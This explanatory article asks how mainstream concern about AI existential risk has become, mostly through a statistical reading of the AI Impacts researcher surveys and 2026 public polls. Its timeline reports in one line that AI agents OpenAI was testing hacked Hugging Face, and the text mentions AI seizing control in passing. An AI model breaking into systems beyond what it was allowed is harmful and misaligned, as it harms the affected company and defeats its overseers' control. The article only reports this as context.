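# Measuring how mainstream AI existential risk concern has become

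## What "mainstream" can mean and how it can be measured

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. As early as 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler wrote that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world, and in 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing expected thinking machines to take control at some stage. For decades afterwards, only a few scientists and philosophers took up the idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a book-length case for it in *Superintelligence* (2014), and since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people have commonly said that the concern has gone from fringe to mainstream.

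Whether concern about AI existential risk is mainstream depends on what "mainstream" means, and among whom. Governments might legislate on a risk that most voters never think about, or never mention one that most people worry about. Surveys, signatures, statutes and budgets each measure a different aspect of the concern's spread, and people who disagree about how far it has spread are often looking at different measures.

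### Existential risk and ordinary harms

An existential risk differs from other dangers in that it threatens humanity as a whole and allows no recovery. A disaster that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would not be existential. "Disempowerment" covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose the ability to steer what happens to them. Bostrom's general definition of existential risk also includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, so a worldwide dictatorship that used AI surveillance to stay in power forever would seem to qualify. But two careful survey respondents could disagree about whether it counts as the disempowerment of humanity, since a few humans would remain in charge.

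The definition specifies the outcome but not how it comes about. An AI system with its own goals might seize control, or a terrorist might use AI to design a pandemic pathogen. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh adds a slower route, in which many smaller disruptions weaken societies until they collapse.

Most complaints about AI don't depend on believing that it poses an existential risk. Americans worry that AI may take jobs, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), and 72% oppose an AI data centre in their own community, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Someone can hold either view and still think talk of extinction is absurd. So a poll in which people call "AI risks" serious, without saying which risks, is weak evidence of concern about existential risk.

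Some pollsters ask about existential risk directly. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of American adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, which gives the headline figure of 73%. In the same poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. That question was about who does the harm, not how severe it is, so the answers don't separate ordinary worries from existential ones. Someone who fears that people will use AI to engineer a plague belongs in the 52% and still fears an existential outcome.

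The same incident can raise both kinds of concern, which makes them even harder to tell apart. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026) describes security experts who think the AI incidents already on record call for tighter oversight, not panic. These experts may want some of the same rules as people who fear extinction, but counting both groups as believers in existential risk would overstate how many people hold that belief.

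### Main dates

- **12 January 2015:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks, publishes an open letter on making AI robust and beneficial.
- **2016:** Katja Grace and colleagues run the first of the AI Impacts surveys, which ask authors at leading AI venues about the future of the field. Further rounds follow from 2022 onwards.
- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
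- **March 2023:** A second Future of Life Institute letter calls for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, publishes a one-sentence statement that names extinction from AI as a global priority.
- **1–2 November 2023:** The British government hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- **October 2025:** Hundreds of public figures call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.
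- **July 2026:** OpenAI discloses that AI agents it was testing had hacked the AI company Hugging Face.
- **8 September 2026:** Jacob Coxon resigns from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, as VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, reported.
- **16 September 2026:** A poll in which 63% of Americans fear that AI could end humanity makes the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).
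- **18–21 September 2026:** YouGov polls Americans on AI for *The Economist*.
- **24–27 September 2026:** The Quinnipiac University Poll conducts its interviews on AI and human survival.

### Five senses of "mainstream"

A concern can become mainstream in at least five ways, and each calls for its own evidence.

| Sense | Question | Indicators that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | How many people think the risk is real, and how large do they think it is? | Anonymous surveys of AI researchers and other experts; opinion polls about the risk itself |
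| Salience | How readily does the risk come to mind, and how high does it rank among other concerns? | Poll questions about which issues matter most |
| Public expression | How many people voice the concern under their own names? | Signed statements, interviews, public resignations |
| Official acknowledgement | Do governments and international bodies treat the risk as real? | Government reports, summit declarations, laws |
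| Resources | Do money and careers follow? | Counts of papers, staff and funding |

News coverage doesn't fit neatly into any of the rows. It rises with public expression, because journalists report what people say in public, and it raises salience by putting the subject in front of readers. The number of articles could jump because many more people are speaking publicly or because journalists are quoting one person often.

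The rows also differ in how many people it takes to change them. Millions of people have to change their minds to shift a country's average belief, but one rich donor can double a small field's budget in a year, and a few officials can put a sentence about extinction into a summit declaration. Neither of these is much evidence of what anyone else thinks, though both may affect what happens next more than a shift of a few points in a poll.

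American polls from the autumn of 2026 show how much two of the rows can differ. In late September, 73% of adults told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about AI and human survival. From 8 to 12 October, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote in the midterm elections. EconoTimes reported that 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports a similar result from Gallup, with the economy, health care and the Iran war leading voters' priorities.

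Even if all of the 35% who named AI were also among the 73% who worried about survival, 38% of adults would still be concerned that AI might threaten human survival without counting it among the issues that mattered most to their vote. The true share is probably larger, since some of the 35% must have had jobs or data centres in mind. The 38% is only a rough floor because the two figures come from different samples, each with a margin of error, but sampling error could not plausibly explain the whole gap. Respondents could also name as many issues as they liked, and far fewer would almost certainly have chosen AI if they had been allowed only one.

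Those are levels at one moment, but the rows can also change independently over time. Between March and September 2026, what AI company staff said in public changed sharply. Researchers had resigned with warnings before, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, pointed out that this time important staff who were still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. Yet the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53% in September, which the Quinnipiac University Poll described as little changed from March.

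That question is about daily life, not extinction, so the comparison is loose. The headline of YouGov's poll report, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), pointed the other way, to a fast increase in concern. The choice of question alone may determine whether public belief looks flat or rising.

People can express more or less concern about AI risk in public than they actually feel. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their words for the press and admit to fear in private. If he is right, counts of public warnings have understated concern at the top of the industry. Critics of the AI companies suspect that frightening talk serves to raise valuations and invite regulation that favors incumbents, in which case the same counts would overstate concern.

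### Terms for reading surveys

Several of the indicators are surveys, which have a few terms in common. In the extinction questions of the AI Impacts surveys, each researcher gives a probability, and the organisers then summarise the answers as one number. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people. If five researchers answer 0%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 55%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14.4%.

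In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment within a hundred years was 5%, and the mean was about 14%. A journalist could write from the same data that researchers put the risk at about 14%, or that the typical researcher puts it at 5%. Suppose a group of five people has the same median and mean, and the most worried of them goes from 55% to 95%. The mean rises from 14.4% to 22.4%, while the median stays at 5%. The median is usually the better guide to what is mainstream, because a small and very worried minority can raise the mean. The mean is still useful, because if it rises while the median doesn't, some people have probably become much more alarmed while the middle of the field has not.

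The response rate is the share of invited people who complete the survey. A low rate is a warning sign but not in itself an error. The error comes when people who answer hold different views from people who don't, and its name is non-response bias. Call the response rate *r*, the average answer of those who responded *R*, and the average that the others would have given *N*. The average for everyone invited is *rR* + (1 − *r*)*N*. Subtract that from *R*, the figure the organisers publish, and what remains is the bias:

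bias = (1 − *r*) × (*R* − *N*)

If 20% of those surveyed respond, and their answers average 10% while non-respondents' would have averaged 5%, the published figure is 4 percentage points too high. At a response rate of 60%, the same difference in views would make it only 2 points too high. If the two groups think alike, the bias is zero even when almost nobody replies. Organisers know the response rate (*r*) and the respondents' average (*R*), but almost never the non-respondents' average (*N*). Even the direction of the bias is debatable, because worried researchers may be keener to answer a survey about AI risk, but so may researchers who are tired of hearing about it.

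The margin of error that pollsters publish with their results measures little besides the chance variation that comes from picking a sample. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) gave a margin of plus or minus 2 points for a poll of 2,545 adults, but cautioned that sampling error is not the only cause of differences between polls. They also warned that their series' switch from telephone interviews to online questionnaires might explain some of the differences from earlier results.

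A framing effect is a change in answers that comes from how a question is worded or set up rather than from a change in opinion. In one September 2026 poll, 63% of Americans feared that AI could end humanity, while in another, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. Wording could account for the whole ten-point gap, because "concerned" is milder than "fear" and a threat to survival is less than the end of humanity. Differences between the samples or a fortnight of alarming news could also explain it. To isolate a framing effect, a pollster has to split one sample at random and give each half a different version of the question. AP-NORC (2026) did this when it asked whether the country was heading in the right or wrong direction, reversing the order of the answers for half the sample.

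AP-NORC has asked Americans since 2017 whether the country is heading in the right direction. The results form a repeated cross-section, a survey that asks a fresh sample the same question each time. In both July and September 2026, 26% said "right direction". The totals would be the same whether nobody changed their mind over the summer or a tenth of the country switched away from that answer while another tenth switched to it.

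A panel can tell the two apart, because it returns to the same people. (Pollsters confusingly use the word for something else as well: the Ipsos KnowledgePanel, which supplied the sample for the ABC News poll, is a standing pool of people, recruited by random sampling, from which the company can draw different members for each survey.)

The difference matters a great deal for AI researchers, whose field has grown and turned over quickly. The AI Impacts surveys are largely repeated cross-sections, so if a later round shows more worry than the 2016 round, there are two possible explanations. The researchers of 2016 may have become more worried, or their views may not have changed and younger researchers may have entered the field already worried.

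## Reading the repeated surveys of AI researchers

Even before ChatGPT, some people thought AI risk had become a mainstream worry among AI researchers. Katja Grace remarked on this recent impression in her notes on the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the first AI Impacts survey. She wrote that it was hard to tell from public statements whether the worried researchers were a loud minority or the visible part of a much larger group, and an anonymous survey is one way to find out.

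Grace has led four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and has kept most of the questions the same. The 2022 round closed on 3 August, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2023 round ran in October, after two open letters and a great deal of news coverage. If ordinary researchers became much more worried between those two rounds, their answers should show it.

The 2024 round would be the most useful, but its results were still unpublished in mid-2026. Grace described them as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the surveys' methods, and the wording had not changed by June 2026. Without the 2024 results, the series stops in October 2023 and can't show how researchers have reacted to later events.

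### Who received the surveys

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues, 2017) reports the results of a 2016 survey sent to 1,634 researchers who had published the year before at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. Of these, 352 replied, a response rate of 21%.

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts returned to the same two conferences but contacted only a random half of the authors, because another team was surveying the other half. It contacted about 4,271 people, and 738 (17%) answered at least part of the survey.

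*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of a January 2024 preprint, gives the fullest account of both later rounds. In 2023 the survey team wrote to everyone they could find from six venues, four of them new: the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. They received 2,778 replies from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%. A rate this low leaves plenty of room for non-response bias, which has to be checked separately.

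No respondent sees the whole questionnaire. To keep it to about 15 minutes, the organisers assign most of the questions at random, so a typical question goes to between 5% and 50% of respondents.

### The questions about catastrophe

Two kinds of question concern existential risk. The first, in the survey since 2016, asks about the overall outcome. Respondents are told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher bar than its usual shorthand, "human-level AI", suggests. Respondents then divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. The best is "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as the example, and the worst is "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Between them are "on balance good", "on balance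 bad" and a middle option, "more or less neutral".

The answers assume that such machines will exist, a condition news reports tend to omit. A researcher who answers 5% but thinks there is only a 50% chance that such machines will ever exist puts the overall risk from them at about 2.5%.

The other kind is newer. "Extremely bad" could mean many things, and Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, explained that she had come to find it ambiguous and so added questions about extinction itself. All of these extinction questions name the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and respondents give a probability for it. The versions differ in the cause and the deadline:

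- **Main question:** the cause is "future AI advances", with no deadline.
- **Control question:** the cause is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", also with no deadline.
- **Hundred-year question:** the cause is "future AI advances", but the outcome has to come "within the next 100 years". The organisers added this version in 2023.

Each person gets only one version. In 2023, about half of the respondents got the main question and about a quarter got each of the others. AI Impacts pointed out that 95% of respondents answered one of the three versions and 97% answered the overall-outcome question. Some critics had wrongly concluded that most people skipped the hundred-year question, because only 655 of 2,778 answered it. Since the versions were assigned at random, each group is a fair sample of everyone who took part, though a smaller group gives a noisier result.

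| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall outcome: "extremely bad" | 2016 | 355 | 5% | | |
| | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction: main question | 2016 | | | | |
| | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction: control question | 2016 | | | | |
| | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | |
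| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction: hundred-year question | 2016 | | | | |
| | 2022 | | | | |
| | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

An empty row means the organisers didn't ask the question that year. Other gaps remain because the 2016 paper summarised the answers by their medians, and the later write-ups give the share of respondents who answered 10% or more on the extinction questions only for 2023. The 2016 count comes from Grace (2017), *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, and is three higher than the 2016 paper's total. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), gives the exact means for the extinction questions.

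In the last column, the extinction rows show the share of people who gave at least 10%. Grace and colleagues write "more than 10%" in one place and "at least 10%" in others, but the median on the control question could not be exactly 10% if 51% of people had answered above it.

### Why the median stood still

The median answer to the overall-outcome question did not change between 2016 and 2023, but from 2022 to 2023 the mean fell by about a third, and the share of researchers who gave 10% or more dropped by ten percentage points. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler, Anderljung et al., 2022) reports a median of 2% from a separate 2019 survey, but that survey worded the questions differently, so it doesn't belong in the series.

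The median did not reflect this because people mostly pick round numbers when they estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Many answer 5% or 10%, and presumably very few answer 7%. The median therefore stays at 5% as long as the middle respondent is among those who answered 5%.

Of every 100 respondents in 2022, 25 answered 0%, 27 answered between 0% and 10%, and 48 answered 10% or more. The median was 5%, but it would have doubled to 10% if three more in every 100 had answered 10% instead of a lower figure.

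In the same line-up for 2023, 58 people gave 5% or more and 38 gave 10% or more, so about 20 people gave 5% or slightly above. The median is well inside that group. About a dozen people would have to move up to 10% before it doubled, and eight or nine would have to drop below 5% before it fell. The earlier median was also 5%, but a slight change in answers would have made it jump.

The same mechanism can make a small difference look large. In 2023 the median was 10% on the control question and 5% on the main question, even though the main question covers a broader risk that includes the other. The median doubled because 51% of researchers gave 10% or more on the control question and 47% did on the main one, just either side of half. Grace suspected something like this when the same oddity appeared in 2022, noting that the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. The means also differed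 by about three points in 2023, so the wording may also have a real effect, but one much smaller than a doubling.

The share of people above a fixed threshold is therefore a better guide to change than the median. It changes whenever anyone crosses that threshold, and unlike the mean, it doesn't depend on how extreme the most worried people are.

The median probability that researchers gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, and it stayed there in 2023. The "extremely bad" row doesn't show that researchers became somewhat less optimistic between 2016 and 2022, because its median was 5% in both years.

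Respondents also disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. A quarter of the 2022 respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, while in 2023 one in ten put it at 25% or more. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. In the same survey, 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher could believe this and still see a 5% chance of catastrophe.

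### Whether worry fell between 2022 and 2023

The mean answer to the main extinction question barely changed in the year when the subject filled the news, going from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the spread of answers hardly changed. These results don't support reading the drop in the other mean, from 14% to 9%, as a sign that researchers became less worried.

Only 149 people answered that question in 2022, so the survey could have missed a small change. The standard error of a mean, which measures how far chance is likely to push it, is the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of the number of answers. Grace and colleagues reported standard deviations of 22.1 points for 2022 and 23 for 2023, so the standard errors are about 1.8 and 0.6 points. The standard error of the difference between the years is √(1.8² + 0.6²), or about 1.9 points, and doubling that gives a rough 95% margin.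 The change was therefore probably between a fall of about 3 points and a rise of about 4. A fall of 5 points, as on the overall-outcome question, lies outside that range. The control question is less decisive because its margin is wide enough to allow a fall of that size.

Respondents shifted the missing five points of probability from the worst outcome towards the middle of the scale. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the mean for "on balance good" rose from 26% to 29%, and the mean for "more or less neutral" rose from 18% to 21%. The means for "on balance bad" and "extremely good" moved by only a point each.

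Answers shifted in a similar way on a question about the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly advanced AI may deliver exactly what people ask for and not what they want. The share of researchers who called this one of the most important problems in the field fell from 21% to 13%, but the share who thought it at least moderately important rose slightly, from 82% to 86%.

One possible explanation is the change of venues. If authors at the four added venues were less worried than authors at NeurIPS and ICML, the average would have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Grace and colleagues checked for this by comparing the 2023 participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, about 58% of the total, with the rest, and judged that their opinions were very similar. But the comparison they published covers only forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones, and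 people who agree on those dates may still disagree about risk. The two groups' dates for high-level machine intelligence were about three months apart, and their dates for most individual tasks differed by less than half a year.

But simple arithmetic limits how much the new venues could have done. Suppose that the NeurIPS and ICML authors of 2023 still averaged 14%, exactly as in 2022, and call the average of the newcomers *m*. For the whole sample to average 9%,

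0.58 × 14 + 0.42 × *m* = 9

which gives an *m* of about 2%. The newcomers would have had to think an extremely bad outcome only about a seventh as likely as their colleagues did. That is hard to believe of people who publish in neighbouring venues and agree with the others about timelines, and a gap that large should also have pulled down the main extinction question. The wider pool might account for a point or so of the fall, but surely not for most of it.

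The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. AI Impacts listed changes to the order and flow among the differences from 2022. In 2023 the organisers also added a set of questions about everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality, and about half of the respondents rated these just before the overall-outcome question. Thinking about deepfakes first might lead someone to picture a bad future as bad rather than extremely bad. Respondents were randomly assigned to see those questions, so comparing the two halves of the sample would show whether seeing them made a difference.

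Or some researchers may really have become less inclined to expect the worst. Answers to one question fell while answers to another stayed flat, so the two rounds are only weak evidence that worry declined. They are better evidence that it didn't surge, because a rise of more than about four points on the main extinction question would probably have shown up in the results.

### Forecasts of human-level AI

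Answers in these surveys can change a lot in a short time, as the forecasts of high-level machine intelligence did. Respondents give three pairs, each a year and a probability, for instance the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such machines are feasible. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and average the curves. The headline forecast is the year when the averaged curve reaches 50%.

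That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The thirteen-year drop between the last two surveys, which were little more than a year apart, is too large to be chance. Among respondents who named years for fixed probabilities, Grace and colleagues estimated the shift at about 12 years, with a 95% range of roughly 8 to 17.

A forecast can appear to get closer just because time has passed. When the 2022 results came out, Grace described the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016, because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. But six years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date had moved only two years earlier, and later corrections to the analysis reduced that to one.

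The timelines did not all move the same way. Researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2025 in the 2016 survey, by 2029 in the 2022 survey and by 2027 in the 2023 survey, so the latest of these forecasts was still slightly later than the first. Forecasts for the automation of every occupation moved from the late 2130s to 2164, then to 2116. Of the 32 specific tasks in both later surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later.

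The contrast between the timeline forecasts and the risk figures is partly due to how they are calculated. An average of smooth curves can shift by any amount, while a median of round numbers can only stay the same or jump to another round number. But the means on the risk questions could also have shifted by any amount, and they didn't rise. Researchers came to expect human-level AI much sooner but did not, on average, rate it as more dangerous.

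That combination can make sense because the overall-outcome question assumes that such machines will arrive and sets no date. A researcher who now expects them a decade sooner has no automatic reason to change the answer, though there could be an indirect one if less time to prepare makes disaster more likely. Earlier arrival matters more directly for the hundred-year question, because it leaves more time within the window for things to go wrong. The organisers had asked that question only once by 2023, so a repeat in the 2024 round would provide the first comparison.

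### Support for more safety research

The clearest movement on anything related to risk came earlier, and on a question about priorities. The organisers ask how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it does now, on a scale from "much less" to "much more". In 2016, 49% chose "more" or "much more". The share was 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. (Slightly different figures are in circulation: the 2016 paper has 48%, and the first report on the 2022 survey has 69%.)

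The 19-point rise is about twice its margin of error, even though only 167 people answered this question in 2016 and 263 in 2022. Nearly all of the rise came from people choosing "much more", whose share went from 14% to 33%. The share choosing "more" was 35% in both years, and the share choosing "about the same" fell from 38% to 20%.

Researchers' support for safety work had already risen by the time ChatGPT appeared. It rose only about two more points over the following year, despite the publicity of 2023, and that change is well within the range of chance.

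Wanting more safety research doesn't necessarily reflect concern about existential risk. The survey defines safety research as work aimed mainly at minimising the potential risks of AI, and its examples include reducing existential risk, making AI systems easier for humans to interpret, and studying how policy could spread the benefits of AI. A researcher who cares about reliable medical software and thinks extinction is science fiction could sincerely answer "much more". In 2023 the organisers added research on bias to the examples for half of the respondents, and the two groups' answers barely differed, so the exact list may not affect the answers much.

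The baseline also changes between surveys, because respondents compare the amount of safety research they want with what society is doing at the time. If safety research grows from one survey to the next, the same answer implies a more ambitious target. Unchanged results from 2022 to 2023 could therefore conceal growing support for safety work. They could equally mean that people choose "more" for any research that sounds worthwhile.

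## Checking who answered

Only 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 AI Impacts survey replied. Any claim about AI researchers in general also depends on the other 15,681, whose views are unknown. We can still calculate how wrong the published figures could be, and how much the response rates of worried and unworried researchers would have had to differ to cause that error.

A share is the easiest figure to test. Grace and colleagues found that 57.8% of respondents put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome. Here, "concerned" means giving at least that chance, although 5% is a low bar for the word. If fewer than half of all the invited researchers were concerned, the true median would be below the much-quoted 5%.

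### The worst case

Start by assuming nothing at all about the people who didn't reply. At one extreme, none of them were concerned. The concerned respondents then make up 57.8% of 15% of the invited researchers, which is about 9%. At the other extreme, all of the non-respondents were concerned, which adds the missing 85% and gives about 94%. With *r* for the response rate and *s* for the share of respondents who were concerned:

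lowest possible share = *rs*

highest possible share = *rs* + (1 − *r*)

The gap between the two is 1 − *r*, or 85 percentage points, regardless of how the respondents answered. Inviting ten times as many people would not narrow it unless a larger fraction replied. A University College London survey of AI researchers had a 4% response rate, so its gap is 96 points. AI Impacts defends 15% as normal, citing an analysis in which surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect about 10%, but the gap is 85 points whether or not that rate is normal.

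The true share could be 9% only if every concerned researcher on the list replied, and 94% only if every unconcerned one did. Neither is believable, so the next step is to calculate how much the two groups' reply rates would have to differ to produce a smaller error.

### How selective the replies would have to be

Let *p* be the share of all invited researchers who were concerned, and let *k* be how many times as likely a concerned researcher was to reply as an unconcerned one. Then

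*s* / (1 − *s*) = *k* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Each fraction gives the odds of concern, which is the share who are concerned divided by the share who aren't. Among respondents, the odds were 57.8 / 42.2, or 1.37. If half of the invited researchers were concerned, their odds were 1, so *k* was 1.37. If a quarter were concerned, their odds were one third, so *k* was about 4.1.

| True share concerned | Concerned researchers who replied | Unconcerned researchers who replied | Ratio (*k*) |
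|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 11.6% | 25.4% | 0.5 |
| 57.8% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 1 |
| 50% | 17.4% | 12.7% | 1.4 |
| 25% | 34.8% | 8.5% | 4.1 |
| 10% | 87.0% | 7.1% | 12.3 |

A ratio of 1.4 would not be unusual. Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women were 66% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, so men were about one and a half times as likely to reply. People who worked in industry were 61% as common. If sex and employer can make that much difference, an opinion about the survey's subject surely could too. A ratio of 4, though, would be far larger than any they found.

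*The presentation of a web survey nonresponse and measurement error* cites evidence that people are more likely to respond to a survey when its topic interests them, and repeats a warning that bias arises when people's reasons for taking part are related to what the survey measures. This is a concern for surveys about AI risk because someone who thinks AI might end humanity will usually find the future of AI interesting, though so will plenty of people who expect it to go well.

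So the claim that most AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of catastrophe could easily be wrong, but the claim that at least a quarter do is fairly reliable unless there is evidence of unusually strong selection in who responded.

### The critics' case

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, received an invitation to the survey in 2023, read the questions and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion. He liked some of the questions but wanted careful analysis of each risk, and he doubted that most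 respondents were doing any.

His refusal matters more to the calculation above than his reasons do. If sceptics tend to leave when they see questions like these, the people who stay will be more worried than the field as a whole.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, never reached the survey's questions because she ignores emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that the survey attracted junior people who get less email and people keen to have their voices heard. She also objected that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Even a 100% response rate would not have fixed that problem, because it concerns who was invited.

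The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that it invited speculation about extinction without naming any mechanism, and that such speculation distracts from more urgent problems. His answers are included in the results, so his objection is about the questions, not the response rate.

Other critics noted that AI Impacts has received funding from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace replied that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of the money goes to participants. Any influence from funders would mostly affect the choice of questions, which anyone can read. The funding would cause non-response bias only if researchers recognised the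 organisers and decided whether to take part for that reason.

### Which objections the replies answer

Grace accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part. A handful wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. But the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most recipients had no obvious sign that the survey was about risk. A vague description can also bring in people whom the topic would have put off. *Respondents' Preferred Survey Topics* describes an experiment in which not mentioning that a survey was about politics raised the response rate.

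The emails did not fully disguise the survey, since they linked to earlier rounds and named some of the organisers. Grace and colleagues also acknowledge that more researchers now know the survey from news coverage or from having taken it. In 2022 Grace sent invitations under different logos and got similar response rates with each, though this was not a careful experiment. Similar rates are also weak evidence, because two logos could attract equal numbers of different kinds of people.

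The organisers also paid respondents $50, which gives people with no interest in AI risk a reason to answer. They first offered the money to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%, and the paid group responded at a substantially higher rate. That result doesn't show whether payment also reduces bias. *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* (Groves, Presser and Dipko, 2004) examines whether payment makes interest in the topic matter less to people's decision to respond. Comparing the two pilot groups' answers about risk would be a rough version of that test, but the organisers later offered payment to the unpaid group too, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

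The respondents' own answers are better evidence that enthusiasts didn't dominate the sample. Only 10.3% had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them were concerned and none would have been in a fair sample, removing them would leave 89.7 of every 100 respondents, of whom 47.5, or 53%, were concerned, which is still a majority.

Grace's strongest reply is that the median answer to the extinction questions was also 5% among respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little". People who have barely thought about a topic are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey because they cared about it. This nearly rules out the idea that committed worriers produced the headline figure. However, the median is an imprecise measure here, because so many people answer exactly 5% that the share of concerned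 respondents could be several points lower in this group without changing it. Outsiders could check that share directly with the open-source code that accompanies AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

(One table in the paper makes the link between thought and concern look much stronger. It gives the share who put more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome as 71% of people who had thought a lot and 34% of those who had thought little. Those two groups would then contain about 1,000 such people, nearly everyone in the survey who gave 10% or more, leaving almost none among the 970 or so others. The percentages are probably a mistake.)

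None of this accounts for people like Dietterich, sceptics who have thought hard about AI risk and refuse to take part. They aren't among the respondents, so no way of dividing up the respondents will show that they are missing.

Completion rates help assess some of these refusals. If the questions about extinction drove sceptics away, many people should have quit partway through, but 95% of those who answered anything in 2023 reached the end. Another 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Even if all of them were unconcerned researchers who left because they objected to the topic, adding them to the respondents would lower the concerned share by about nine points, from 57.8% to 49%.

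The 2022 round is weaker on this point because only 73% of respondents finished it, which affects the comparison with 2023 on the overall-outcome question. If the 179 participants who didn't answer that question in 2022 had all answered 0%, that year's mean for an extremely bad outcome would have been 10.6% instead of 14%. Dropouts could therefore explain only part of the fall to 9% in 2023.

Sceptics who never opened the survey are the hardest to count. Someone who disliked an earlier round can delete the next invitation unread, even if it describes the topic only vaguely. In 2024 the organisers added a link for people to explain why they were declining. Of the tens of thousands of recipients, 12 used it, and 2 of those gave reasons related to their opinions. They didn't want the results to help campaigns to slow AI down, or to draw attention away from other problems.

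Grace thinks such refusals might account for about 10% of non-respondents at most. If that many refused on principle, all of them were unconcerned, and the remaining non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true concerned share would be 53%. If the share who refused on principle was instead 2 in 12, as in the poll of non-respondents, the concerned share would be 50%. But with a sample of 12, the share who refused on principle could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 48%, and at 48% the concerned share would fall to 34%. The poll of non-respondents also had a very low response rate.

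Mitchell's suspicion about seniority is easier to check. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were less likely to respond, at 69% of the average rate, but 59% of those who responded were concerned, about the same as everyone else. Length of experience made more difference. Only 48% of people with 20 or more years in their current field were concerned. If the whole field answered as these veterans did, the overall figure would be about ten points lower. But veterans are a small part of the field, so inviting more of them to the same survey would change the figure much less.

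Correcting for geography would probably raise the estimate. People in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate, and respondents who had studied there as undergraduates gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America.

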